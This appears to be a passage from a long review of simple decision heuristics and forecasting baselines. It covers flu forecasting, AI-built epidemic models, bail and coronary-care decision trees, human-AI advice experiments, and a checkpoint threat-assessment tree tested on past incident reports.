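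Yang and colleagues used the same recency rule as a baseline. In the table, a value below 1 means the average error was smaller than the recency rule's.

| Period | Google Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 2009 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 2010–11 season | 1.26 | 0.57 |
| 2011–12 season | 3.28 | 0.75 |
| 2012–13 season | 5.03 | 0.65 |
| 2013–14 season | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 2014–15 season | 0.77 | 0.53 |
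| March 2009 to July 2015 | 1.83 | 0.65 |

ARGO had about a third less error than the recency rule overall and beat it in every period, including the swine flu outbreak. It remained the most accurate method when Yang and colleagues gave it only the unrevised CDC figures available at the time. But they designed it after Google's model had failed, so they knew which mistakes to avoid, and a live test would have been harder.

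The table also changes the story of Google Flu Trends. Its defeat came from three bad seasons, and after the 2013 revision it was more accurate than the recency rule. (Its good figure for swine flu is less convincing, because Google may have fitted the model to some of those weeks.)

Google could have avoided the large errors even in its bad seasons. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) corrected Google's estimates with a random forest that used the previous three weeks of search and CDC data. This cut the average squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were closer to the final figures than the CDC's first release, which came out later. So the searches contained useful information, and Google's mistake was to rely on them without checking them against the latest flu figures.

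### AI-built epidemic forecasts against the same baseline

*SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) used 11 flu and Covid datasets to test 11 newer methods that learn how disease spreads between neighbouring regions. Most of them did worse than repeating the last observed value, at every range from one day to one month ahead and even during outbreaks. The methods used only past figures and a map of which regions border each other, so the result doesn't apply to models with richer data.

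Results also vary from year to year. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a model that adapts the technique behind AI image generators and took part in FluSight, the CDC's live forecasting contest. Its error was 1.10 times that of a no-change baseline in the 2023–24 season and 0.71 times in 2024–25. Looking at only one of those seasons would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the model beat the baseline in the other.

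The strongest evidence comes from a Google system in which a language model writes forecasting programs, tests them and improves the best ones. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün and colleagues ran the system on the 2024–25 Covid season after it ended. The system appeared to beat the CDC's ensemble, which combines many teams' forecasts, by 11%.

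*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) traced almost all of this gain to a flaw in the test. Google's system had used the corrected hospital figures, while the ensemble's forecasters had only the preliminary ones. The two were equally accurate where the latest figure had hardly changed, but Google's system appeared to be 31% better where it had changed by more than a quarter. Splitting the data by time is therefore not enough if the training data contain corrections made after the forecast date.

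A revised version of the system then entered the 2025–26 contests, where it had to submit forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report on this test in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, and Bracher and Funk confirm that the system came first for all three diseases. AI-built models can therefore do very well in live epidemic forecasting, although this test covered only one season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that no type of model was consistently best over ten years, but combined forecasts did better overall.

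### Predicting bank failures

In *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2021), David Aikman and colleagues tested a fast-and-frugal tree for identifying which banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis. They developed the tree after consulting economists at the Bank of England and compared it with logistic regression, the usual tool for this task. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that the tree "performed competitively" on banks that had not been used to build it.

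This result is only weak evidence about uncertainty. Banks that fail in the same crisis fail for related reasons, so dozens of failures in 2008 give a regulator less evidence than the same number spread over several crises. If mortgage losses caused most of them, a cue that reflects mortgage lending will do well on any held-out group of banks from 2008, but may be useless in a crisis that starts with government bonds. Only a test on another crisis could show whether the tree or the regression predicts failures better when their cause changes.

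### Do simple rules win in unstable worlds?

Katsikopoulos and colleagues propose an "unstable-world principle" that simple heuristics tend to work well where the future may differ unpredictably from the past. It is the counterpart of Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, which concerns complex algorithms. The researchers cite a review by William Sherden, in which economists did better than simple rules at forecasting stable quantities such as government spending, but worse at forecasting volatile ones such as interest rates.

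It is plausible that complex AI tends to beat simple rules more often in stable conditions, but it can also win when conditions change. ARGO beat the recency rule during swine flu, and Google's newer system won live contests on three diseases.

General forecasting contests give similar evidence. Their questions concern future events, and nobody can list all the outcomes and probabilities as one could for roulette. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI system had won before. Luck affects who wins a single contest, but a separate comparison shows a clear trend. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on questions from May to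 August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

These contests compared AI systems with people, so they don't show how a simple rule would have done on the same questions. They also scored only accuracy, not what a forecast cost to produce. An official who receives a winning system's forecast may have no way to check or repeat the reasoning behind it.

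The principle is also hard to apply, because the same situation can be stable on one timescale and unstable on another. Flu differs a lot from year to year but little from one week to the next, which is the only reason the recency rule works. If people call a situation unstable only after a simple rule has performed better there, the principle can't help anyone choose a rule. A designer can avoid this problem by measuring the change directly, for example by fitting the same model to data from two periods and checking how much the weights differ.

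### A procedure for testing over time

1. Record when each fact became known. Use the figures as they stood on the day of each forecast, without later corrections. Leave out training cases whose outcomes were still unknown then, such as loans that had not yet had time to default.

2. Split the data by time. Build the rule on earlier cases and test it on later ones. If other hospitals or regions will use the rule, hold back one of them entirely as well.

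3. Compare every model with a naive rule. For a quantity, this is the latest known value. For single cases, it can be the most common answer in the latest period, or whatever rule people already use. A model that loses to the naive rule isn't ready, however well it did on a random split.

4. Move forward and repeat. Lyu and colleagues rebuild each model from the latest 100 observations, test it on the next eight forecasts, and then move on and rebuild it again. This gives many tests instead of one.

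5. Try refitting on recent data only, with windows of several lengths, and choose the length on periods that come before the final test.

6. Give the results for each period separately. An average over eight years would hide the 2012–13 season, when Google Flu Trends had five times the recency rule's error.

7. Before anyone relies on the rule, let it make forecasts for new cases and store them until the outcomes are known. Monitoring should continue after release.

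The best window in step 5 is often longer than the latest data point but shorter than the whole record. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a month, about 20% are ill, and this share rises by one percentage point a month. The clinic estimates next month's share by averaging recent months. A short window gives a noisy estimate, and a long one lags behind the rise.

| Months in the window | Typical error in percentage points |
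|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 6.6 |

With 1,000 patients a month there would be less noise, and the latest month alone would be the best choice.

Refitting creates extra work when people carry out the rule themselves, because doctors who have learned three questions would have to learn new ones. The designer should also test a frozen tree, built once and never changed, and a tree that keeps its questions but updates its thresholds. If the frozen tree does nearly as well as one rebuilt every few months, the doctors can keep the questions they know.

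## Whether people decide this way and can follow the rule

Whether people already decide using fast-and-frugal heuristics and whether they can follow such a rule when they see it are separate questions that need different experiments. A person may use a rule that she couldn't state, or follow one that she would never have thought of. Fast-and-frugal heuristics began as a theory of how people decide, but this doesn't show that people can follow them easily. That matters because doctors gain little from keeping the same three questions if they often reach the wrong exit.

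### Telling which rule a person uses

A person's choices often reveal little about which rule she used, because different rules usually lead to the same choice. In Şimşek's yes-or-no data, deciding by the first cue that differed and deciding by the weighted sum of cues led to the same choice in 93% of pairs. Experimenters therefore look for pairs for which the rules lead to different choices. Suppose participants know that four cues have validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

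| Pair of options | Take-the-best | Tallying | Validities as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cue favours X, the other three favour Y | X | Y | Y |
| First two cues favour X, the last two favour Y | X | Guess | X |

Someone who picks X both times makes the choices that take-the-best predicts. But a weighted rule with noncompensatory weights would also lead to X both times, so researchers often hide the cues and record which ones participants uncover. A participant who keeps looking after she has found a cue that differs isn't using take-the-best, whatever she chooses.

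Ben Newell, David Shanks and their colleagues used this method in a game in which participants bought information about two companies before predicting which would have the better shares. Many participants behaved as take-the-best predicts, but a substantial number bought more cues than the rule requires, even though the task was designed to favour the rule. Participants stopped buying earlier when information cost more. Arndt Bröder also found large differences between people, and that they used take-the-best more often when they had to recall the cues from memory than when they could read them off a screen.

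Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, reviewed their own experiments and questioned the usual explanation that people simplify because weighing many cues takes too much mental effort. They concluded that combining cues is easier than researchers had assumed, and that most of the effort goes into getting the information. If they are right, an AI system that displays every cue at once removes the main reason to stop searching early. For example, a doctor who decides on one fact during a ward round may weigh five when the system shows them together at her desk.

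### Habits in courts and conversations

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from bail hearings. English law tells magistrates to consider the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the case, the defendant's ties to the community and anything else that seems relevant. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, compared a model that weighs all the information with a simple heuristic, using several hundred hearings in two London courts. Katsikopoulos and Canellas describe one version of the heuristic, which works as a fast-and-frugal tree:

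1. Does the prosecution oppose unconditional bail? If yes, refuse it. If no, go on.
2. Did the police impose conditions on bail? If yes, refuse it. If no, go on.
3. Did an earlier court impose conditions? If yes, refuse it. If no, grant it.

Three-cue rules of this kind predicted 89% of the decisions that Dhami held back for testing, compared with 79% for the weighted model, which used 25 cues. Bröder objected that the comparison was unfair because Dhami used whatever number of cues worked best for the heuristic but all 25 for the weighted model. When both kinds of model could use a subset of the cues, they predicted the sentences of two Israeli traffic judges about equally well, although the heuristic used fewer than two cues on average and the weighted model at least six.

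Dhami wrote that the magistrates were "passing the buck" to the police, the prosecution and earlier courts, whose decisions were not significantly related to the facts of the cases. Katsikopoulos and Canellas suggest that magistrates do this because the press can blame them if someone they release commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a person they kept in jail would have behaved well. An AI system trained to imitate these magistrates would mostly repeat what the prosecution asked for.

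Friends often use other heuristics for everyday decisions. *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations* (Kang, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to label 955 Korean conversations about food and travel. Of the 3,416 remarks that contained a heuristic, 46% appealed to feelings and 18% compared options on the most important attribute, much as take-the-best does. Only 1.6%, or about 55 remarks, ruled out options one attribute at a time. However, 87% of those remarks came from conversations that ended in a decision, compared with an average of 71% for all heuristics. People may start ruling out options when they are already close to deciding, so the figures don't show that elimination leads to a decision.

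### What people know about the cues

People's strategies also depend on what they know about the cues. In experiments by Marcel Binz and colleagues, participants who knew how the cues ranked in importance, but not the direction of each one, relied on a single cue. Participants who knew the directions but not the ranking weighted the cues equally. Those who knew neither used a weighted combination.

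This pattern makes sense. Tallying needs only the cues' directions, whereas someone who knows only the cues' ranking has to learn the directions from examples and gains most by starting with the top cue.

Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same pattern would appear in a system adapted to realistic problems in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*. They used the language model Claude 2 to generate about 7,000 decision tasks for each of the three situations, and trained neural networks to learn new tasks of that kind from a few examples. The networks arrived at the same three strategies as people. On a scale where 0 means equal weights and higher values mean that the weight is concentrated on fewer cues, the networks scored 0.34 with a known ranking, 0.07 with known directions and 0.18 with neither.

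Jagadish and colleagues then compared how well this approach, a single-cue model, an equal-weights model and two other models described people's choices. Their approach best described an estimated 73% of participants in an experiment with two cues and 63% in an experiment with four. But these participants knew neither the ranking nor the directions of the cues, and Binz and colleagues had found that people weigh cues in that situation. The heuristics might better describe people who know which cue matters most.

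### Automated searches for a better theory

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system of language-model agents that automates the search for theories of choice. AutoCog starts with two theories written as computer programs. It designs choices for which the theories make different predictions, recruits people online to make those choices, and rewrites the theory that predicted people's choices less well. Participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts and each expert's validity.

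In one run, each rating was a yes or a no. After ten experiments with 250 people, AutoCog's best theory was a weighted additive rule with

weight = validity^*k*

where *k* differs from person to person. If *k* is 0, every weight is 1 and the rule is tallying. If *k* is 1, the validities themselves are the weights. If *k* is 5, validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 become weights of 0.590, 0.328, 0.168 and 0.078. The first weight is then larger than the other three together (0.574), and the rule always makes the same choices as take-the-best.

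In another run, experts gave ratings on a scale, and AutoCog found that a step at the low end counts for more than an equal step at the high end. In a preregistered follow-up with 100 new people, participants preferred an option that led 1 to 0 on one rating over an option that led 5 to 4 on another in 58% of such choices. Another test of the idea gave only weak support.

In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) repeated the search using Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments. In the best theory from this search, people first check cues in order of validity, as in take-the-best. They stop if one option's lead on a cue is large enough, and otherwise weigh all the cues.

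The table compares these theories with the classic rules on human data that the search had not used. It gives the typical gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual share of people choosing an option. The figures for yes-or-no ratings come from an older experiment with 24 pairs, and those for scale ratings from ten experiments.

| Theory | Yes-or-no ratings | Ratings on a scale |
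|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 28 | 33 |
| Tallying | 28 | 40 |
| Validities as weights | 23 | – |
| Best theory from the search | 19 | 14 |

Take-the-best and tallying are therefore no longer the best predictors of human choices in tasks like these. But the tasks favour weighting, because participants could see every rating without having to search. On a ward, where each fact takes time to find, more people might stop at the first useful one.

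The errors in the table also concern groups. If half of a group used take-the-best and half used tallying, each rule would describe half of the members perfectly but predict the group badly. The theory with *k* allows for such differences between people, since a person with a high *k* chooses as take-the-best would. In that sense, the classic heuristics are extreme cases of a more general rule.

### Following a tree or a set of weights

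None of these experiments gave people a rule to follow. *Rules or Weights?*, by Rawshan, Wang and Lim, tested how well people could use a decision tree or a set of linear weights to predict an AI system's answers. The system, a neural network, used six attributes to classify wines as high or low quality, or mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The 340 participants saw a tree, a table of weights, or the two alternating at random. They first predicted the network's answer for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. In 40 more cases, they tried to reverse the answer by changing one attribute. The researchers report 27,600 trials in all.

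With the tree in view, participants correctly predicted 74.8% of the network's answers about wine and 78.7% of those about mushrooms. From memory, both figures fell to 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. On wine, people working from memory did better if they had learned the weights (72.3% correct) than if they had learned the tree. On mushrooms, people did better with the tree in view than with the weights in view (78.7% against 65.6%).

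Rawshan and colleagues partly attribute this to the structure of the data. The wine attributes have a roughly linear relationship with quality, which suits weights, while the mushroom data are less linear. The larger of the two mushroom trees also had two fewer endpoints than the corresponding wine tree.

The percentages understate how well people followed the tree, because the tree itself matched the network in only 90% of cases. Suppose a person reaches the tree's answer with probability *q*, and is equally likely to slip whether or not the tree matches the network. She then matches the network with probability

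0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

A score of 78.7% corresponds to a *q* of 86%, and a score of 74.8% to 81%. So people's answers differed from the tree's in roughly one case in six, even though they had the tree in front of them. Some may have deviated deliberately, since they learned the network's real answer after each prediction.

These participants had also passed a comprehension check, which another 300 people, nearly half of those who took it, failed. A hospital can't exclude that many of its staff, so it should expect more mistakes or plan for better training.

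Interviews with 24 students suggest why the tree was hard to remember. Students could forget which attribute came next or recall the wrong threshold, such as 0.56 instead of 0.72. Some students who used weights avoided the arithmetic by remembering which attributes counted for or against an answer and judging from a bar on the screen whether each value was high or low. This resembles tallying, and may be why hiding the weights did so little harm. A tally might be even easier to remember, but no group received one.

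Not all of the trees were fast-and-frugal. A full tree three levels deep can have seven questions, while a fast-and-frugal tree of that depth has three. One of the wine trees also had two questions about alcohol, with different thresholds. However, a full tree two levels deep has only three questions, and Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between the simpler and more complex explanations. Fast-and-frugal trees are plausibly easier to remember, but this still needs a test.

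Changing the network's answer was much harder than predicting it. In the wine task, people succeeded in 43.6% of cases with weights and 26.8% with the tree. In the mushroom task, success rates didn't differ significantly between explanations. Part of the problem was that the tree didn't fully match the network. People who used the tree made smaller changes, which could move a value past the tree's threshold without changing the network's answer. This can't happen if the tree itself gives the advice.

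### Seeing a model and catching its mistakes

A person who can predict a model's answers may still fail to notice when they are wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The regression used either two or eight cues, and participants saw either its weights or only its answer. Every version gave the same prediction for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

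In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-cue model were the best at predicting its answers. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people who saw only the eight-cue model's answers. But they followed its advice no more closely, even though people would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's price for ordinary apartments.

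The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the country. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's answers, and their own estimates for ordinary apartments were the least accurate.

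Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out unusual apartments to some participants, and among them the difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't almost disappeared.

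A fast-and-frugal tree gives the doctor less to read than a model with eight weights, so it may distract her less. But it gives her no reason to look beyond its questions, so she may miss an unusual combination of facts that they don't cover. Two remedies are easy to adapt to these trees. The doctor can write down her own judgement before she sees the advice, and the system can flag patients who differ from those in the data used to build the tree.

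### Why a familiar rule may be hard to follow

The rule that best predicts people's choices can be a poor rule to give them. No doctor could raise cue validities to the fifth power at a bedside, even if the result would match her intuitive choices. Take-the-best predicts people's choices less well, but anyone can follow it if the list of cues is short.

A rule that matches people's habits may also add little. In Skirzyński and colleagues' monkey game, the flowchart made no clear difference in the version where people already tended to look in the right place. The magistrates' tree is familiar and easy to follow, but it would help them repeat decisions that depended little on the facts. Whether a rule matches how people already think is therefore a weak argument for or against it.

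A designer should still find out people's habits in order to anticipate their likely mistakes. Doctors who normally weigh several cues will be tempted to overrule the tree when later cues point the other way, while those who normally rely on one cue may forget the second question. The designer can then include test cases that would expose these mistakes.

### A sample test before release

Suppose a hospital wants to give its doctors the three-question heart-disease tree but is also considering a printed points score that uses the same cues. It could recruit 120 doctors, randomly assign half to each rule, and run the following test. Steps 3 to 5 apply the four conditions for a human-compatible rule.

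1. Study habits first. Before the doctors see either rule, give each of them 24 patient records on which the tree, a tally and a weighted rule disagree as often as possible. Hide each fact until the doctor clicks on it. Record her decisions and what she looked up, then find out which rule predicts her decisions best on records not used to fit the rules.

2. Teach the rule as the hospital would in practice, for example with a five-minute explanation and a pocket card. Keep the doctors who fail a comprehension check in the results, and report how many there were.

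3. Have them apply the rule to 20 new patients, even where they disagree with it, and write down each step, so that the designer can see which question causes the slips.

4. Change one fact about a patient and ask whether the rule's answer changes. In half of these cases it should stay the same. Also ask which fact settled the answer, with "no single fact" as an option.

5. Test overruling on 20 further patients, including five for whom the rule is wrong for a visible reason, such as a blurred scan. Have half of the doctors in each group record their own judgement first.

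6. Repeat the third step a week later without the card. If accuracy drops sharply, the doctors need the card or a screen whenever they use the rule.

With groups of 60, the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about eight percentage points between the two rules, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of people using trees and weights, and it matched their groups' average accuracy to within about two percentage points. A designer could use such a model to discard weak versions before recruiting doctors, though Rawshan and colleagues say it can't replace a test with real users.

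The hospital should decide in advance how many slips it will accept, taking the rule's accuracy into account. Suppose a three-question tree is right for 80% of patients and doctors reach its answer 90% of the time. If slips are equally likely whether the tree is right or wrong, doctors using it will be right for 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%, of patients. With a two-question tree that is right for only 78% of patients, they would be right for 77% if they reached its answer 98% of the time.

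## Whether decisions improve when people get the rule

A rule helps a doctor only if she makes better decisions with it than without it. Field studies, in which professionals use the rule on real cases, give the most direct evidence on whether this happens. Experiments with volunteers give cleaner comparisons but usually involve invented or closed cases. Applying a rule to past cases on a computer is the weakest test, because no person uses the rule. The evidence for the two best-known practical examples of fast-and-frugal trees, one for heart patients and one for military checkpoints, is of this last kind, although later accounts of the heart tree suggest otherwise.

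### The coronary care unit in Michigan

Doctors at a 100-bed hospital in rural Michigan had to send patients with suspected acute heart disease to either the coronary care unit or an ordinary bed with heart monitoring. From January 1984 to September 1985, they sent 97 of 108 such patients to the unit, though only 24 of the 108 had a heart attack. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, describe an attempt to reduce these admissions.

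They used the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a logistic regression with seven yes-or-no cues. Two cues cover the patient's history (an earlier heart attack and the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain), two cover the present complaint (whether there is chest pain and whether it is the main symptom), and three cover the electrocardiogram. A pocket card listed the 54 probabilities, so nobody had to calculate anything. For a patient whose main complaint is chest pain, the probability of acute heart disease is 19% if the history and the electrocardiogram are both clear, and 90% if both are at the worst level on the card.

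In November 1987, Green presented the admission figures and the instrument at a departmental conference. The trial began the following July. For a year, the residents (doctors still in training) had the cards every other week.

| Period | Patients | Sent to the unit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985, before the talk | 108 | 90% |
| January to June 1988, after the talk but before the cards | 50 | 56% |
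| July 1988 to June 1989, weeks with cards | 30 | 57% |
| July 1988 to June 1989, weeks without cards | 59 | 53% |
| July to December 1989, after the trial | 45 | 64% |

The cards made no difference, because the residents had already changed their decisions before they received them. After adjusting for age, sex and risk score, Green and Mehr found that the odds of going to the unit were about a sixth of the original odds in all three later periods. The residents remained careful with serious cases, and 13 of the 15 patients with heart attacks during the trial year went to the unit on admission.

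Green and Mehr think the talk taught the residents which cues to look at. In interviews after the trial, the residents couldn't recall the probabilities on the card, but they could still name the factors behind them. To check whether knowing the factors could be enough, Green and Mehr scored two simple rules on patient records. The first is a tally that sends a patient to the unit if more than two of the seven factors are present. The second, which they called "take the best", is a fast-and-frugal tree with nearly the same three questions as Dr. Devlin's. It sends a patient to the unit if the electrocardiogram shows a change in the ST segment, or if chest pain is the main complaint and at least one other factor is present. Both rules and the residents were about as accurate as the instrument.

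Dr. Devlin's example seems to use the trial year's data, since both have 89 patients and 15 heart attacks. Her tree sends 50 patients to the unit, including all 15 with heart attacks, while the residents sent 48, including 13 of the 15. Both made 35 false alarms, so the tree's only advantage was catching two more heart attacks, in the same data she had used to build it.

In the 1997 article, the residents never received a tree. They heard a talk about seven cues and had a chart of probabilities every other week. The case is therefore evidence for teaching doctors which cues matter. It shows that a tree could have done as well as the residents did, but not that a tree changed anyone's decisions. Later accounts give the tree a larger role. Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training*, write that the tree was more accurate than both the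 doctors' intuition and the instrument. Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016), in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, write that doctors at the hospital accepted the tree and that it improved on their unaided performance.

### Why alternating weeks can hide an effect

The talk may not have been the cause. Admissions to such units could have been falling anyway, although the hospital's private doctors kept sending about as many patients there as before. Green and Mehr also could not rule out that the residents became more careful because colleagues at departmental meetings often commented on unnecessary admissions. In an editorial on the study, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, Hagen (1997) sees this informal feedback as part of the treatment, since lectures alone seldom change what doctors do.

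The trial was also small. Green and Mehr estimate that even if the cards had reduced admissions by 10% from a base rate of 60%, the trial would have had a 24% chance of showing no difference.

A larger trial with the same design could also have missed the effect, because people can keep some of what they learn from an aid after they lose it (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*). Suppose an aid makes a doctor 10 percentage points more accurate once she is used to it, and she keeps 7 of those points after losing it. A trial that compares her weeks with the aid to her weeks without it will show a gain of only 3 points, although introducing the aid raised her accuracy by 10.

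Wang and Baiocchi call the 7 points the skilling effect. The effect can also be negative, if doctors who rely on an aid lose the ability to decide without it. They propose measuring it with a trial in which some doctors always have the aid, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. Their review found 274 randomised trials of advice from algorithms, only 51 of which dealt with repeated use in any way.

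Short rules should have a larger skilling effect than complex models, because a doctor can remember three questions but not a regression. If so, trials that switch the aid on and off will underestimate the benefit of short rules in particular.

### Other rules in hospitals

The clearest field result for a short rule comes from *Decision rule improves cardiac triage*, a before-and-after study in an emergency department. The rule sorts patients with suspected heart trouble into four risk groups, using the electrocardiogram and three other findings. Among patients who turned out to have no major complications, doctors sent 21% (42 of 198) to an observation unit or an unmonitored ward before the rule and 36% (350 of 973) with it. All of the improvement came from patients at very low risk.

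The rule did not seem to make care less safe, since 33 of the 35 patients with major complications went to suitable beds, compared with 8 of 9 before. But nine patients are too few to show whether safety changed. The two periods were also more than two years apart, so something else at the hospital may have contributed to any difference.

Other decision aids for the same problem have had mixed results. *How Did the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument Reduce Unnecessary Coronary Care Unit Admissions?* (McNutt and Selker, 1988) reports that the instrument on the Michigan cards had elsewhere cut admissions of patients without acute heart disease by 30%. Hagen cites a different protocol, with 11 variables, that made no significant difference to admissions, costs or length of stay. Green and Mehr mention two trials in which doctors could choose whether to use an aid and mostly did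 not use it.

One of the main arguments for fast-and-frugal trees is that doctors are reluctant to use standard decision models. Katsikopoulos, Pereira and Keller (2026), in *Fast-and-frugal decision trees for clinicians*, argue that clinicians often have good reason for this, because the models can be opaque and yet too simplistic for ill-defined medical problems. They say clinicians have used the trees widely and successfully, and present two applications, fetal monitoring and deciding who goes to intensive care.

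The published test of a fetal-monitoring tree measured agreement between experts. During labour, doctors can watch the fetus's electrocardiogram for changes that indicate a lack of oxygen. A fetus that is already too weak to respond may not show these changes, so doctors first decide from its heart-rate trace whether the method is suitable. Pereira, Bakker and colleagues (2023) compared a tree for this decision with the usual classification table. Expert obstetricians using the tree agreed with each other significantly more often when rejecting unsuitable cases, and about equally often otherwise.

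Agreement matters because a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on who is on duty. But experts can agree and all be wrong, and Pereira and colleagues say the tree's value in practice and for less experienced users has yet to be shown. The same caution applies to the three-cue heuristic for infantry decisions in *Training fast and frugal heuristics in military decision making* (Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson, 2020), which was developed with British Army experts. It predicted about 80% of the experts' decisions, so it is a good summary of what they do, but this doesn't show that their decisions are right.

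Wegwarth and colleagues describe a decision tree with two questions for treating children with pneumonia. The doctor prescribes a macrolide antibiotic only if the child is over three and has had a fever for more than two days. The tree identified 72% of the cases at high risk of the infection that calls for this drug, and a points-based score identified 75%. These figures don't show whether doctors given the tree prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics.

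### Experiments with AI advice

Few experiments have tested short rules as advice, and the AI-written instructions for choosing mortgages are a rare success. Far more have tested AI advice in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation.

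People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would outscore one without it about 67% of the time. But people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The effect was *g* = −0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do with most of the rules discussed here.

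The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
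| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The experiments suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer. People who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one have little basis for correcting the AI. AI systems have improved a lot since 2023, so more tasks resemble the hotel review task now than when the experiments took place.

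In this analysis, neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. A designer therefore can't assume that adding a short rule to a complex model as an explanation will improve decisions. The analysis is weaker evidence about advice that consists of the rule itself, because a person who carries out the rule does more than accept or reject someone else's answer.

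An AI system's advice can also be much less accurate when people leave out facts it needs. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports on a randomised study by Adam Mahdi, Andrew Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios, identified the condition and decided what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

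| | Relevant condition identified | Correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. In the 30 conversations the researchers read, people often gave the chatbot incomplete or wrong information, and the chatbot sometimes gave misleading answers. All three models are now old, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing information.

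A fast-and-frugal tree avoids part of this problem because it specifies which facts the user should find. That could help a member of the public who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters when she has a headache. But she would need some other way to choose the right tree for her complaint.

### A checkpoint tree tested on past incidents

Keller and Katsikopoulos built a decision tree to help soldiers judge whether an approaching vehicle is a threat. NATO's guidelines in Afghanistan listed five steps of increasing force: shouting, showing a weapon, firing a warning shot, disabling the vehicle and destroying it. They gave soldiers almost no guidance on when to move from one step to the next.

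To find out what soldiers did, Keller and Katsikopoulos coded 1,060 incident reports from 2004 to 2009, published by WikiLeaks. In 1,053 incidents the people in the vehicle were not hostile, and soldiers injured or killed 204 civilians. The other seven were successful suicide attacks. Soldiers relied almost entirely on whether the driver obeyed. They always stopped escalating when the vehicle slowed down, stopped or moved aside, and nearly always escalated further when it didn't.

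The tree puts a different cue first:

1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If yes, not hostile. If no, go on.
2. Does the driver obey signals to slow down or stop? If no, hostile. If yes, go on.
3. Is there any other sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If yes, hostile. If no, not hostile.

The first question came from the military literature and from interviews with German instructors and experienced soldiers. They reasoned that attackers would not waste two people on one car. Keller and Katsikopoulos built the tree before they had the reports, so they could test it on incidents they had not used to design it.

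| Vehicle | Number | Tree's answer | Civilian casualties reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one occupant | 890 | Not hostile | 183 |
| One occupant, disobeyed | 74 | Hostile | 10 |
| One occupant, obeyed, no other sign | 85 | Not hostile | 8 |
| One occupant, obeyed, other sign | 4 | Hostile | 3 |

They estimate that the tree would have reduced casualties from 204 to 78, a drop of more than 60%. The 78 is the number of vehicles that the tree wrongly classifies as hostile, so the estimate assumes one casualty for each of them and none for any other vehicle.

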